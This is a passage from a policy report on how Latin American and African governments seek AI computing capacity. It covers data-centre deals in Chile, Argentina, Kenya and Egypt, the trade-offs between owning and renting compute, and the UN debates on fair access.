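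In return, the ministry wants international companies to reserve an unspecified percentage of their AI computing capacity for research projects led by Chilean institutions. Universities, research centres and public bodies could apply, and reviewers would choose projects on scientific merit. Some projects could include researchers from elsewhere in Latin America. The ministry aims for at least one agreement by the end of 2027 and at least two joint projects between companies and universities by 2030.

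Even a small percentage could matter. Suppose a company builds a 100-megawatt AI data centre and reserves 1% of it. At Colossus's ratio of accelerators to power, that one megawatt would run about 670 accelerators, which could supply 5.8 million GPU-hours a year, more than twice what 250 chips in a national centre could provide. However, the company would own the machines and could refuse to renew the agreement, so the capacity would hardly be under sovereign Chilean control.

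The bargain works only if companies install accelerators, not just ordinary servers. The ministry therefore wants at least one AI campus by 2030, in a region with plenty of renewable energy, and offers investors suitable land and good connections.

For government services, the ministry proposes to buy from several cloud providers through one coordinating unit. Ministries could then keep working if one provider failed. By contrast, public bodies would manage Brazil's sovereign cloud.

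### Argentina

Argentina's president, Javier Milei, wants foreign companies to build AI data centres in the country. He has promised them light regulation and tax breaks if they come to Patagonia, according to Euronews' *Argentina courts AI data centres with no regulation and tax breaks* (2026). Investors like the region's cool climate, renewable energy, shale gas and empty land, Reuters' *Tech companies look to Argentina’s windswept Patagonia to build massive data centers* (2026) reports. A data centre there would in effect let Argentina export wind and gas power without transporting the energy.

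The best-known proposal is from OpenAI and the Argentine energy company Sur Energy, which announced a letter of intent in October 2025 to build a 500-megawatt site costing $25 billion. It would be part of Stargate, OpenAI's programme of large data centres. If the site used as much power per accelerator as Colossus, it could run about 330,000 accelerators. It would use more than 160 times as much power as Brazil's planned machine in Macaíba.

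Argentine researchers would gain little computing power from the site unless OpenAI agreed to share it with them or rent it to them. Chile's reserved-capacity scheme would at least partly address this problem.

*Patagonia se convierte en polo de data centers de IA* (Cabada) reports that OpenAI and other companies were still evaluating their investments in September 2026. According to *OpenAI targets Argentina's freezing Patagonia* (Cawley, 2026), two other companies, Green Capital and FlexDomes, were preparing wind-powered sites of 120 to 3,000 megawatts. *Argentina's Pampa Sets Up AI Data Centre Arm* (Lopez, 2026) reports that Pampa Energía, another Argentine energy company, set up a subsidiary for AI data centres in November with $19,000 in capital. That is less than half the price of one top accelerator, though new companies often start with very little and raise more later.

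Argentina offers large investors tax, customs and currency benefits under a scheme called RIGI. By 2 December 2026 the government had approved 32 projects worth $132 billion, and companies had spent $9.1 billion of that, or about 7%. *De Vaca muerta a los data centers* (Rodríguez, 2026) quotes these figures from the economy minister, Luis Caputo. RIGI has mostly attracted energy and mining so far, so the government has asked Congress to pass a "Súper RIGI" for AI, data centres, chips and biotechnology. The bill was on the agenda for a special session in December.

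Caputo also said that 82% of the spending under RIGI had gone to local suppliers. An AI data centre would probably spend a much lower share locally, because so much of its cost is imported chips. Perfil's *Argentinos* (2026), an opinion piece whose title calls Argentines the caretakers of other people's AI, makes a similar complaint, questioning how much of the $25 billion would stay in the country.

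Supporters can answer that even a small share of $25 billion is a lot of money. If a tenth went to Argentine builders, engineers and power companies, that would be $2.5 billion, more than 20 times Colombia's AI budget. It would bring jobs and income but would not by itself ease a shortage of compute.

### How far apart the four governments are

| Country | Approach | Money | Position in late 2026 |
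|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico | A public supercomputer for government and research | About $325 million | Soil studies and permits in October |
| Colombia | Infrastructure alongside skills, data and governance | About $116 million for the whole policy | Policy runs to 2030 |
| Chile | Foreign data centres with a share for research, and a small national centre | Almost $10 million for the centre; $4.1 billion in data-centre projects | 198 megawatts by the end of 2024; no reserved-capacity agreement announced |
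| Argentina | Tax breaks for privately owned data centres | $25 billion proposed for one site | Evaluations and a bill in Congress |

The amounts are not directly comparable. Mexico's and Colombia's are government plans, while most of Chile's and all of Argentina's would come from companies.

Changes of government explain some of the differences. Milei's predecessor, Alberto Fernández, oversaw the purchase of Clementina XXI, a public supercomputer at Argentina's national weather service. Milei took office in December 2023 and has focused on attracting private builders. Mexico published an AI strategy in 2018, but the government that took office that December didn't continue it. Sheinbaum, from the same party as that government, later made a large public computer a priority.

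A president's ideology is a poor guide to Chile's compute policy. Boric, who is on the left, courted foreign data centres as eagerly as he sought computing power for universities. The committee that monitors the country's data centre plan held its second meeting under him in September 2025, according to MinCiencia's *Acta 2° Sesión Comité Multiactor Plan Nacional de Data Centers* (2025). The conservative José Antonio Kast succeeded him in March 2026. Two months later, Chile's contact point at the OECD added *National Data Centers Plan (PDATA)* (2026) to the organisation's policy database as a plan running to 2030. This is weak evidence that the new government had kept the plan, since an entry doesn't require any spending.

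Gustavo Petro's term as Colombia's president ended in August 2026, more than four years before the country's AI policy ends, so his successor will decide how much of the policy the government carries out.

### Water, power and local opposition

Many people who live near proposed data centres don't want them. In February 2024 an environmental court in Santiago partly revoked Google's permit for a data centre in Cerrillos, on the edge of the city, and required a new assessment of how climate change would affect the local aquifer. Google later dropped the water-cooled design and said it would reapply with air cooling. It also switched a planned data centre in Canelones, Uruguay, to air cooling after protests during the 2023 drought.

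The choice of cooling makes a large difference. Chile's science ministry gives an average of 1.8 litres of water per kilowatt-hour for data centres that constantly use evaporative cooling, but says that some in Chile use only 0.2. A site that draws 100 megawatts all day uses 2.4 million kilowatt-hours. Its daily water use would therefore be

2.4 million × 1.8 ≈ 4.3 million litres

with average evaporative cooling, or about 480,000 litres at the lower rate. Air cooling saves water but often needs more electricity, so it can move the pressure from an aquifer to the grid.

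Chile's government launched its data-centre plan three months after the court's decision, and the dispute probably influenced the plan. The ministry wants companies to sign voluntary agreements with targets for water, energy and emissions. Companies that meet the targets would earn certificates from 2028. The ministry also plans clearer criteria for environmental reviews, and it wants more sites outside the Santiago area, in regions with renewable power. Local governments and communities have places on the monitoring committee.

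These measures change where and how companies build, but they don't limit how much they build. The ministry still expects the industry to triple. In Chile, local opposition has so far led to different cooling and more consultation, and the government still aims to host more compute.

Reuters' *Frio e terras baratas* (2026) reports that Argentina's early data centre projects have attracted little public attention. More than a hundred American communities have rejected data centres, according to Perfil's opinion piece. That opposition may be helping the Argentine projects by giving companies a reason to look at sparsely populated Patagonia. Residents there may object later, once companies choose sites and apply for water and power.

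### Sharing across borders

Partners in the most advanced regional project share data and expertise more than computing hardware. CENIA leads the project, Latam-GPT, an open language model that institutions in several Latin American countries helped build with texts from the region. CENIA released the first version in February 2026, after training it on Amazon's cloud, starting from Meta's open model Llama 3.1. The budget was about $550,000, mostly from CENIA and CAF, the region's development bank.

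If the developers had spent the whole budget on GPUs at $2 an hour, they could have bought 275,000 GPU-hours. At the A100 speed assumed earlier, that would be about 10²³ FLOP, a fortieth of the estimate for DeepSeek-R1. The budget was enough only because Meta had already paid for most of the training. CENIA planned to train later versions on a cluster at the University of Tarapacá, in northern Chile, which would reduce its reliance on Amazon.

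Governments have also tried to coordinate their policies. In October 2023 Chile, UNESCO and CAF convened a regional meeting in Santiago, where officials signed a declaration on ethical AI. Chile's science ministry says the aim was to give Latin America and the Caribbean a common voice. It complains that the debate over AI principles has been concentrated in richer countries, with little input from the region. Ministers met again in Cartagena in August 2024 and in Montevideo that October. The declarations are political commitments, and none created a shared computer.

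The region has a network for advanced computing called SCALAC. Its president, Philippe Navaux, said at a conference in 2024 that AI was leading Latin American countries to work together on high-performance computing, according to Radio Antillanca. At the same conference, Etcheverry argued that regional cooperation was essential for development and for tackling problems such as climate change. A network like this can help researchers share skills and find time on existing machines, but it can't supply much AI compute if its members have few accelerators.

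Coatlicue could change that if Mexico let other countries use it. The priorities officials have announced so far are domestic, and using it to process tax records would be a reason to restrict access. A government that wants a share of a neighbour's computer may have to offer something in return, such as electricity, data or part of the purchase price.

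## Does a computer on home soil end dependence on foreign suppliers?

A computer on home soil ends some kinds of dependence but not others. A government that owns the computer no longer needs a foreign cloud provider's consent to keep using it. It still needs foreign companies for new chips, most of the software and often money. Less changes if a foreign company owns the machine, because the government still relies on a foreign operator.

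Hardy Pemhiwa, chief executive of Cassava Technologies, compares locally hosted data to a filing cabinet. The cabinet may be in your country, he argues, but someone who lives elsewhere may hold the keys and could open it at any time, or refuse to open it at the weekend. *Africa's AI ambitions hinge on who owns the infrastructure behind the technology* (AfricaNewsAnalysis, 2026) quotes him from a technology conference in November. In his example, an outsider might look at the data or stop the service.

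### What an outsider can stop or see

The table compares renting from a foreign cloud with owning a machine at home.

| Layer | Compute rented abroad | State-owned computer at home |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | The provider buys them and decides who gets them | The government must import them, sometimes under licence |
| Software and updates | The provider installs them | The government installs them, mostly from foreign suppliers |
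| Cloud contract | The provider can suspend the account | None |
| Law | Foreign courts can order the provider to act | Mainly domestic courts |
| Finance | A regular bill, usually in dollars | A large payment at the start |
| Electricity | A foreign grid | The domestic grid |
| Skilled staff | The provider's engineers | The government must find its own |

American AI chips have needed Washington's permission to enter Egypt since 2023, according to The Next Web's *Huawei bid to build Egypt’s AI data centres, and Washington is scrambling*. About 40 countries are in that category. If Washington refused a licence, the accelerators already in Cairo would keep working. Suppose a government owns 2,000 of them, 5% fail each year and it can't replace any. After three years it would have

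2,000 × 0.95³ ≈ 1,715

left. Over the same period, leading AI supercomputers would become 16 times as fast, at the pace Epoch AI measured. So a refused licence would hurt mostly by stopping upgrades, and a stock of spare parts wouldn't help with that.

Software already installed also keeps running, but without updates the owner misses security fixes and support for new models. However, a supplier could use an update to collect data or disable the machine. The owner can check each update before installing it, as Brazil's tender for Macaíba allows, or disconnect the machine from the internet, which makes it much less useful to researchers elsewhere.

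Owning a computer reduces a government's dependence on foreign cloud providers more than on other foreign suppliers. A cloud provider can suspend a customer's account within minutes, over an unpaid bill or a legal order, and a government that runs its own machine has no such account. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended email and other services to Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner part-owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union imposed sanctions on it. Microsoft restored them about a week later, after Nayara had gone to court. Good relations with Washington would not have been enough to protect Nayara, because Microsoft, an American company, cut it off over European rules.

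Legal exposure depends more on who operates the machine than on where it is. The CLOUD Act, a 2018 American law, requires cloud providers under US jurisdiction to hand over data they control when they receive a valid warrant or order, even if they store it abroad. American investigators could therefore demand a Kenyan customer's records from a Microsoft data centre in Kenya. Microsoft could challenge the demand in court, but might lose. The Act does not give anyone the power to shut down a computer.

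theCUBE Research, a technology research firm, counts the CLOUD Act among the consequences for Egypt of buying American. That is right if an American company runs the service. If an Egyptian agency ran Nvidia chips itself, Nvidia would normally hold none of the agency's data and would have little to hand over. theCUBE Research sees a similar problem with Chinese suppliers, which must assist their country's intelligence services. It also points out that Egypt's data-protection law exempts national security bodies. Moving data home would do nothing to protect Egyptians from surveillance by their own state.

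Finance, electricity and staffing become harder when a country hosts its own computer. An owner must find most of the money before the first job runs, whereas a renter can start small. If the owner borrows, the lender can attach conditions or refuse the next loan. Power comes from the national grid, which foreigners usually don't control but which may be unreliable. Engineers are also scarce, and their employers may leave. Whitehead (2026) reports in *Microsoft’s Nairobi Africa Development Centre Reportedly Closing Its Engineering Operations* that Microsoft told staff on 12 October 2026 that it was closing the centre's engineering operations. Kenyan companies could gain if they can hire the engineers before employers abroad do.

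### Three foreign-backed projects

| | Cassava | Microsoft and G42 in Kenya | Huawei's offer to Egypt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | A private company with an African founder | Microsoft and G42 | Presumably the Egyptian government |
| Accelerators | Over 2,000 in Cape Town; 12,000 planned | None installed | 2,008 offered |
| Customers | Businesses and public bodies | Government, businesses and developers | Government, including military and surveillance users |
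| Late 2026 | Cape Town full; service launched in Egypt | Stalled, not formally cancelled | No known contract |

Cassava, founded by the Zimbabwean billionaire Strive Masiyiwa, is the furthest ahead. Its Cape Town site has more than 2,000 GPUs, and its facilities filled up sooner than it expected (Bannier 2026, *Cassava maps path to 40,000 GPUs*). Cassava hopes to have 40,000 GPUs across Africa by 2030, which would draw more than 100 megawatts, though it says the number will depend on what customers need. A proposed second South African site, in Johannesburg, would have room for 20 megawatts.

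About 800 GPUs would be enough to meet the documented demand for training in Africa. Cassava has customers for more than twice that many in one city, so either the documented figure is too low or those customers mostly want inference. Cassava was also looking for investors that month, so it had a reason to emphasise how busy it was.

Popa (2026), in *Cassava reportedly seeks up to $1bn for Nvidia chips for African AI*, relays a Bloomberg report that Cassava is talking to investors in the United States and the Middle East. The talks may not produce a deal. New Zimbabwe's *Masiyiwa’s Cassava taps Silicon Valley’s Graphiant to secure African networks* (2026) puts the 12,000-GPU expansion at $720 million, or $60,000 per GPU, which presumably covers more than the chips. At that price, $1 billion would buy about 16,700 GPUs, and all 40,000 would cost $2.4 billion. Pemhiwa complains that investors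 in African capital markets haven't yet taken notice of AI infrastructure, so for now much of this money has to come from abroad.

A South African hospital that rents computing from Cassava can keep its data in the country and deal with an African-led company. But the chips are Nvidia's, and Graphiant, an American company, is due to supply network security to customers in South Africa from 2027. In October 2026 Cassava Technologies announced in *Cassava Artificial Intelligence (AI) deploys NVIDIA Nemotron to accelerate agentic AI adoption* that it was deploying Nvidia's Nemotron models on local machines. Nvidia publishes the weights of these models, so Cassava could keep running its copies after a dispute, but it would struggle to add more chips.

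Smaller African clouds depend on similar suppliers. Moyo (2026), in *Local AI cloud project puts over 400 Nvidia GPUs to work*, reports that Stratos Lab, a South African provider, is installing more than 400 of Nvidia's B300 GPUs with two partners. The servers come from a company in the Taiwanese Gigabyte group.

### Why the Kenyan project stalled

In May 2024, Kenya's President William Ruto announced a project in which Microsoft and G42 would pay $1 billion for a data centre at Olkaria, which has plenty of geothermal power. Kenya would provide land, terms for buying power and help with regulation. Semafor's *Energy shortfall ‘problem’ scuppers Kenya’s $1B Microsoft data center* (2026) reported that the project was unlikely to go ahead.

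Ruto blamed electricity, telling local leaders that the data centre would need a third of Kenya's installed capacity of about 3,000 megawatts. That figure must refer to a much later stage, since the companies' 2024 plan was to start with 100 megawatts and possibly expand to 1,000. OpenAI's proposed 500-megawatt site in Argentina would cost $25 billion, so $1 billion could not have paid for 1,000 megawatts of AI computing. The first 100 megawatts would have used about 3% of Kenya's capacity, which is a lot for one customer but doesn't explain why the project stopped. Ruto was also using the project to argue for a $38 billion infrastructure programme.

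Money better explains why the Kenyan data centre stalled. Bloomberg's *Microsoft’s African Data Center Falters on Payment Demands* (2026) reports that Microsoft and G42 asked the government to commit to paying for a certain amount of computing capacity each year, and that talks broke down when it couldn't guarantee as much as Microsoft wanted. Kenya's Treasury had also withheld its approval. The Next Web's *Microsoft-G42 Kenya data centre stalls over government offtake demands* attributes the request to the small local market, which couldn't support a $1 billion facility on its own. If Kenya had agreed, it would have had to pay for capacity even if nobody used it, taking on much of the financial risk of owning the data centre without the control that ownership brings.

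In May, Kenya's special technology envoy, Philip Thigo, denied that Microsoft's data centre project in the country was suspended (Lusige, 2026, *Kenya’s Ksh.129B Microsoft Data Centre project still on, Ambassador Thigo clarifies*). By September it was still Microsoft's "most stalled" African project (Whitehead, 2026, *Microsoft Names Angela Nganga East Africa Lead*). Microsoft has meanwhile announced $329 million of expansion in South Africa, where private demand is stronger.

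If the companies do build at Olkaria, Kenyan users will get faster connections and an easier way to keep data in the country. But Microsoft could still suspend their accounts and would still be subject to the CLOUD Act.

### Huawei's offer to Egypt

Huawei built ordinary government data centres in Africa before it offered AI chips there. When Senegal opened one in 2021, President Macky Sall presented it as a gain in digital sovereignty. In 2026 Zambia signed a memorandum with Huawei on a national AI data centre, according to Developing Telecoms' *SMART Zambia and Huawei support AI data centre development* (2026). The memorandum includes training for 5,000 technology workers by 2028. The training should be useful to Zambia, though workers who learn on Huawei's systems may be more likely to choose those systems later.

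In August 2026 The Next Web reported that Huawei had offered Egypt 1,408 of its Ascend 950-series chips for training and 600 chips for two inference clusters, which it would install within 12 months. Together the chips would be roughly as capable as a few hundred top Nvidia processors, which may make them about as powerful as Stratos Lab's project in South Africa. The proposal includes software from iFlytek, a Chinese speech and surveillance company, to match people and vehicles against a national population database. Al-Eqtisadiah's *هواوي" تعرض على مصر بناء مراكز ذكاء اصطناعي.. وواشنطن تتحرك* (2026) also lists military uses.

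Egypt would avoid depending on an American cloud company, but it might wait a long time for upgrades. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of usable high-bandwidth memory in 2028, its output would be about 11% of Nvidia's.

Buying Huawei's chips can also expose a country to legal risk and political pressure from the US, even if it buys nothing from American companies. According to Serrari Group, US guidance presumes that using the Ascend 910B, 910C or 910D breaches American export rules in certain circumstances. The presumption doesn't automatically extend to the 950 series, but Huawei might use the 910B for Egypt's inference clusters. Malaysia announced a similar system in 2025, then distanced itself from it after the White House raised concerns.

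China's president, Xi Jinping, arrived in Cairo on 1 September. Soon after he left, Egypt announced a $1 billion, 200-megawatt data centre built on Nvidia technology, according to *Xi Came to Cairo. The Big Tech Deal Went to Washington* (Lee, 2026). This is probably the $1 billion project that Popa says Cassava is working on with Vodafone Business and the Egyptian company Elsewedy Electric. At Colossus's rate of power use per accelerator, 200 megawatts could power about 133,000 accelerators. At $40,000 each, these would cost more than $5 billion, so $1 billion would equip only part of the site.

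Vodafone Egypt and Cassava already rent Nvidia GPUs to government bodies and businesses, according to *Vodafone Egypt and Cassava Launch Egypt's First AI Factory* (Whitehead, 2026). This does not settle whether Egypt will also buy from Huawei.

### What Washington and Beijing add to the risk

The American government wants foreign buyers to take whole packages of chips, cloud services, models and applications from American companies. Its export programme for these packages had produced no deals more than a year after its launch, according to The Next Web, and the State Department wouldn't say whether Egypt could get federal money. A buyer that accepted a package would probably get export licences more easily, because the government issuing them would also be promoting the sale. But a dispute with Washington could then affect the buyer's chips, software and cloud service all at once.

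Buyers of Chinese systems may soon need a Chinese licence too, so a government that chose Huawei to avoid American licensing could end up depending on the goodwill of both countries. In October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. The draft exempts technology already released as open source, so Egypt could still download an open Chinese model and run it on its own machines. A company that wanted to install a restricted model there might need Beijing's permission.

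### Own, hedge, mix or rent

Pemhiwa argues for African ownership and wants investment in connectivity, data centres, energy, computing and security at the same time, most of which his company sells. Some governments use similar language. Ghana's April 2026 strategy calls AI a "sovereign capability", according to Dominican Republic Post's *Who will control Africa's AI infrastructure, and at what cost?* (2026), a reprint from Al Jazeera. Kenya's ministry goes furthest and wants to make chips at home.

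The best reply to them is about idle machines. At $60,000 per GPU, an owner who could otherwise rent at $2 an hour must use each one for

60,000 ÷ 2 = 30,000 hours

to break even. That is 3.4 years of running day and night, before electricity and staff. The $2 price was for an older A100, and new chips rent for more. At $4 an hour, the owner would break even after 1.7 years of constant use, but a university that used its machine eight hours a day would need more than five. By then the chips would be well behind. Cassava's full site in Cape Town may pass this test, while a government machine with few regular users would not.

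Hedging means buying from American and Chinese suppliers so that neither can dictate terms. Priyal Singh, an analyst at the consultancy Signal Risk, told Al Jazeera that rivalry between suppliers will give African states "greater room for manoeuvre". Carnegie Endowment (2026) finds that neither Egypt nor China wants an exclusive partnership. Huawei's bid supports Singh's view, because it prompted American officials to start preparing a competing offer. Brazil has also combined an open tender with a Chinese partnership.

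However, this leverage may shrink after the first large purchase. MEA Tech Watch's *Huawei bids to supply Egypt with 2,008 AI chips* notes that a buyer comes to depend on one supplier's software, networking and maintenance, which makes it hard to switch. Washington may also not accept a mix of American and Chinese suppliers. Chatham House's *The US–China AI race is forcing countries to reconsider who owns their* (2025) describes an American attempt to make other countries choose one side. A small country that attracts only one bidder can't hedge.

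Several governments combine local and rented computing without stating it as a principle. Chile plans to buy government cloud services from several providers while it supports a small national AI centre. Nigeria requires only defined categories of sensitive data to stay in the country. The experts in allAfrica's *Africa's AI Future Hinges On Smaller, Local Data Centres* (2026) favour smaller facilities, which would suit this approach. A government could keep essential services at home and rent GPUs abroad for an occasional large training run.

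A small domestic computer can't take over every service if the foreign provider cuts the country off. Officials would have to decide in advance which services matter most, and engineers would have to test that the software runs on both systems. Otherwise the government would pay for two systems and still be unable to switch between them.

The World Bank comes closest to the view that cheap access to compute matters more than owning it. Latam-GPT, which its developers trained on Amazon's cloud, supports this view. Africa Confidential's *Data centre boom hits power shortages* (2026) also doubts the focus on compute, and argues that control over electricity, minerals and governance will matter more to African AI.

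A ministry in Lusaka that rents computing power has to accept the provider's standard terms. Those terms may change, or a foreign government may order the provider to stop serving the ministry. The harm from losing access depends on what the service is used for. A research team might need a few weeks to move its work elsewhere, while a hospital that used the service to read scans could have to cancel appointments that day.

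## What do these governments mean by fair access?

Governments that ask for "fair access" to computing power may mean at least five things. They may be claiming a right to develop, pointing to their need, or asking for a return on what their countries contribute to AI. They may also want suppliers to treat them like any other buyer, or want a say in making the rules. Ministers often combine these claims in one speech, but each would lead to a different division of chips and money.

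### Five claims

Nearly all African governments and most Latin American ones belong to the Group of 77, a bloc of developing countries at the United Nations (UN). *Statement on Behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026), which Uruguay delivered in Geneva in July, calls AI "first and foremost, a development issue". The group says its members need infrastructure, financing, technology and "policy space", or freedom to choose their own economic policies, so that they can build AI as well as use it. It doesn't call this a right, but the UN General Assembly declared a right to development in 1986, with only the United States voting against. A claim based on development supports technology transfer and industrial policies such as Brazil's preference for locally assembled servers, but it doesn't establish how much compute a country should have.

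Zimbabwe's minister for information technology argued from need when she backed a global fund to build skills, data and affordable computing power everywhere, according to the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, an automatic transcript of the plenary in Geneva. That argument supports subsidising capacity, with the largest subsidies for the poorest. In another session, Bangladesh proposed cheap access for the least developed countries, a UN category. Most of these countries are African, and Haiti is the only one in Latin America and the Caribbean. Kenya, Nigeria and Brazil aren't in the category, so a fund limited to it would exclude some of the governments with the most detailed plans for compute.

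A contribution claim is based on what a country has already put into AI. The South Centre is an organisation of developing countries. Its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) warns that these countries may come to depend on foreign AI trained on their own national data, and asks for "benefit-sharing". The term is also used in biodiversity law, under which companies that profit from a country's plants or genes are supposed to share the proceeds. Minerals and labour could support the same argument, since Chile and Zambia mine copper for wiring and Kenyan workers have labelled training data. In Geneva, Chile's science minister mentioned her country's critical minerals when she called it a reliable partner, but she didn't ask for anything in return.

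This claim supports payment, which a government could spend on GPUs or on roads. The amount would be hard to set. If AI companies paid in proportion to the text they used, speakers of Luganda or Wolof, who have the best reason to complain that AI ignores them, would get almost nothing because so little of the text is in their languages.

In the United Nations' *Bridging AI divides* (2026), another automatic transcript, China's ambassador made the clearest case for equal treatment. He asked for a "non-discriminatory environment" and said countries should be free to choose AI products without taking sides. His argument supports ending quotas and country-based licences, such as the one required to ship American AI chips to Egypt. China also sells chips, so it has a commercial interest in the argument, and three months later it proposed export controls of its own. African and Latin American speakers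 in the same session asked for investment, skills and infrastructure, and none of them mentioned export controls.

The claim to a voice in AI governance is the most widely shared. In 2024 a UN advisory body found that 118 countries, most of them developing, had taken part in none of seven leading international initiatives on AI governance. Spiniello (2026), in *Towards a Fourth Digital Empire?*, asks how the African Union can influence the rules when participation is formally broad but a few powers control the infrastructure and the agenda. This claim is an argument for seats, votes and travel money for delegates. Meeting it would not provide GPUs, though a country with a vote could use it to pursue the other claims.

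Suppose suppliers agreed to release 10,000 accelerators to developing countries. The five claims would lead to different rules for sharing them.

| Claim | How the accelerators would be shared | Who would probably gain most |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Machines, designs and training for national projects | Countries with an industry to build on, such as Brazil |
| Need | Free or cheap computing time for those who can't pay | The poorest countries, such as Malawi |
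| Contribution | Payment for minerals, data or labour, in chips or cash | Exporters such as Zambia and Chile |
| Equal treatment | Sale to any buyer on the same terms | Buyers with money, such as Petrobras and Cassava |
| Voice | Whatever rule the members choose | Whoever can build a majority |

Brazil would do well if suppliers dropped their quotas and badly if they shared chips by need. The reverse is true for Malawi, because an equal right to buy chips is of little use to a university that can't afford them.

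### What the international texts commit anyone to

The UN advisory body's September 2024 report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, recommended a network of centres to build skills and a global AI fund to help countries get computing power they could not otherwise obtain. Its recommendations are expert advice and are not binding.

UN members adopted the Global Digital Compact the same month. It isn't legally binding either, but governments agreed to help developing countries build capacity in high-performance computing. They also asked the Secretary-General to suggest "voluntary" ways of paying for AI capacity. The Compact doesn't require any government to contribute or any supplier to sell or share anything. It did more to give countries a voice, because it led to a scientific panel and an annual discussion open to every member state.

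Guterres answered with four proposals, which Senegal's minister listed in Geneva: the fund, a platform for coordinating donors, a way to accept in-kind contributions, and the network. In-kind contributions could help quickly, since a cloud company can donate computing time without building anything. But the donor would decide which chips to offer and for how long, and African researchers have in the past run out of donated credits within months.

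The network is the furthest along. Digital Watch's *Panel Discussion AI & Cybersecurity* lists 14 member countries, including Brazil, Ethiopia, Guinea, Kenya, Rwanda, Senegal and South Africa. Members hope to exchange expertise and access to data and compute. Brazil's ambassador for technology, Eugênio Vargas Garcia, described it as a voluntary arrangement in which institutions pool what they have, such as courses. If few of these institutions have accelerators, they will mostly share courses rather than compute.

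The BRICS countries, which include Brazil, Egypt, Ethiopia and South Africa as well as China, issued a statement on AI governance in Rio de Janeiro in July 2025. *Artificial intelligence must not be a privilege for the few* (D'Auria) reports that the statement's guidelines aim to make access to AI fair for all countries regardless of their level of economic development. This is close to a claim to equal treatment, though it could also support subsidies. *BRICS calls for open source for technology in a statement on AI* (Cardoso, 2025) says the leaders also wanted open-source AI, shared technology and UN leadership. Open-source models would save developers the cost of training their own, but developers would still need chips to run them. The statement is political, so it does not oblige China to supply those chips.

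At the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, speakers warned that AI could concentrate power and wealth in a few nations, according to Digital Watch's *Leaders’ Plenary* (2026). Lula again called for UN-led AI governance, according to ANBA's *Brazil’s Lula calls for UN-led AI governance* (2026). The summit's declaration took note of a charter, also voluntary, on wider access to basic AI resources.

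Some proposals from outside governments are more specific. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) suggests a global framework that would link regional centres and shared computing, paid for through a voluntary trust fund or a system of credits.

### What governments said in Geneva

The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026. Delegations from 163 countries attended, including over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Research ICT Africa's *Understanding the AI Governance Dialogue and what it means for Africans* (2026) points out that the Dialogue is not a regulatory body. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the organisers' wide consultation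 beforehand, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first.

African ministers mostly based their arguments on development and need. Botswana's minister objected to the advice that developing countries should find partners and work things out for themselves, and asked for a global fund. Ethiopia's ambassador wanted investment in equitable access to computing before the present gaps became permanent. Algeria's minister said that a country without computing capacity would have to govern a technology it couldn't fully shape, which he called dependency. Rwanda's minister put more weight on what Africans could do themselves. She wanted African countries to harmonise their rules so that companies could expand across borders without learning new rules in each country.

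The Latin American speakers talked more about cooperation. Peru's delegate wanted concrete access to infrastructure through an exchange between equals, not a transfer of ready-made models. Vargas Garcia described digital sovereignty as gradually reducing dependence, with a country finding more suppliers and negotiating with them case by case, rather than producing everything at home. Guatemala's planning secretary started with connectivity, data and skilled staff. Chile's minister made four proposals, on education, technical standards, shared testing and open data, none of them on compute.

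The difference between the regions makes sense because the larger Latin American countries can pay for some machines themselves, and Chile expects foreign companies to build many more. But each speaker had only a few minutes, so what they left out is weak evidence of what their governments want.

The American representative, Katie Strickland, offered a different route to access. She hoped to spread the "full AI stack", from chips to applications, across partner countries. In June, Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador and Panama joined Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to secure supplies of chips and minerals. None of the ten partners that joined that month was African. If membership makes it easier to buy chips, countries outside the initiative will not get equal treatment.

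The Dialogue's co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, found general agreement that countries need "capacity, not access alone", according to the abstract of their summary in the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. They called investment and access to relevant technologies essential but did not say who should provide either. Governments will discuss the subject again in New York in May 2027.

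Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) concludes that the UN process can't impose binding limits on the United States or China. It suggests that smaller groups of countries pool their computers, and cites Brazil's plan, which it says supports 100 joint research projects with African and Latin American partners. The plan allocates R$50 million to sharing, which would be R$500,000 (about $90,000) per project if divided equally among the 100. At $2 per GPU-hour, a team that spent it all on computing could buy 45,000 hours, which is plenty to adapt models but far too little to train a large one.

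### Money asked for, money pledged

In New Delhi, Guterres asked for $3 billion for the global fund. On the first day in Geneva, a journalist asked when the fund would start and how large it would be. Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, said it would not exist by September but would be set up before the New York meeting, according to the United Nations' *Media stakeout* (2026). She couldn't give any numbers, and added that in a world with "billions and trillions, money is hardly the challenge". The ministers from Botswana and Zimbabwe who called for a fund didn't say what their own governments would pay.

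Pedro Manuel Moreno, the acting head of the UN's trade and development body, UNCTAD, told the Dialogue that the world would spend close to $800 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026. The fund's target is less than 0.4% of that. However, it is large compared with the computing that African developers are known to need for training. At $2 an hour, the documented 7 million GPU-hours would cost

7 million × $2 = $14 million,

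or about 0.5% of $3 billion. Even ten times as much would take less than a twentieth of the fund. Most of the money could go to skills, data and connections, which many of the speakers also asked for.

American money for Pax Silica has a clearer timetable. In July the State Department invited applications for three projects worth $1 million to $50 million each. The money would pay for a system to speed up shipments of chips and minerals, starting with Panama's ports and customs. That could help Panama as a trading hub, but none of the money is for computing.

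### Would equal shares waste scarce chips?

If countries shared AI infrastructure by population, Africa would get about 18%. In 2026 that would be worth $144 billion, more than 14 times what the AI 10 Billion Initiative hopes to raise in ten years. Much of the equipment would stand idle. Moreno explained that a data centre needs reliable power, cooling water, fast connections, skilled staff and predictable rules on data, all in the same place, and that investors go elsewhere if one is missing. He also said that memory chips were sold out through 2027, so an accelerator without electricity in one country could make a hospital or laboratory in another wait longer.

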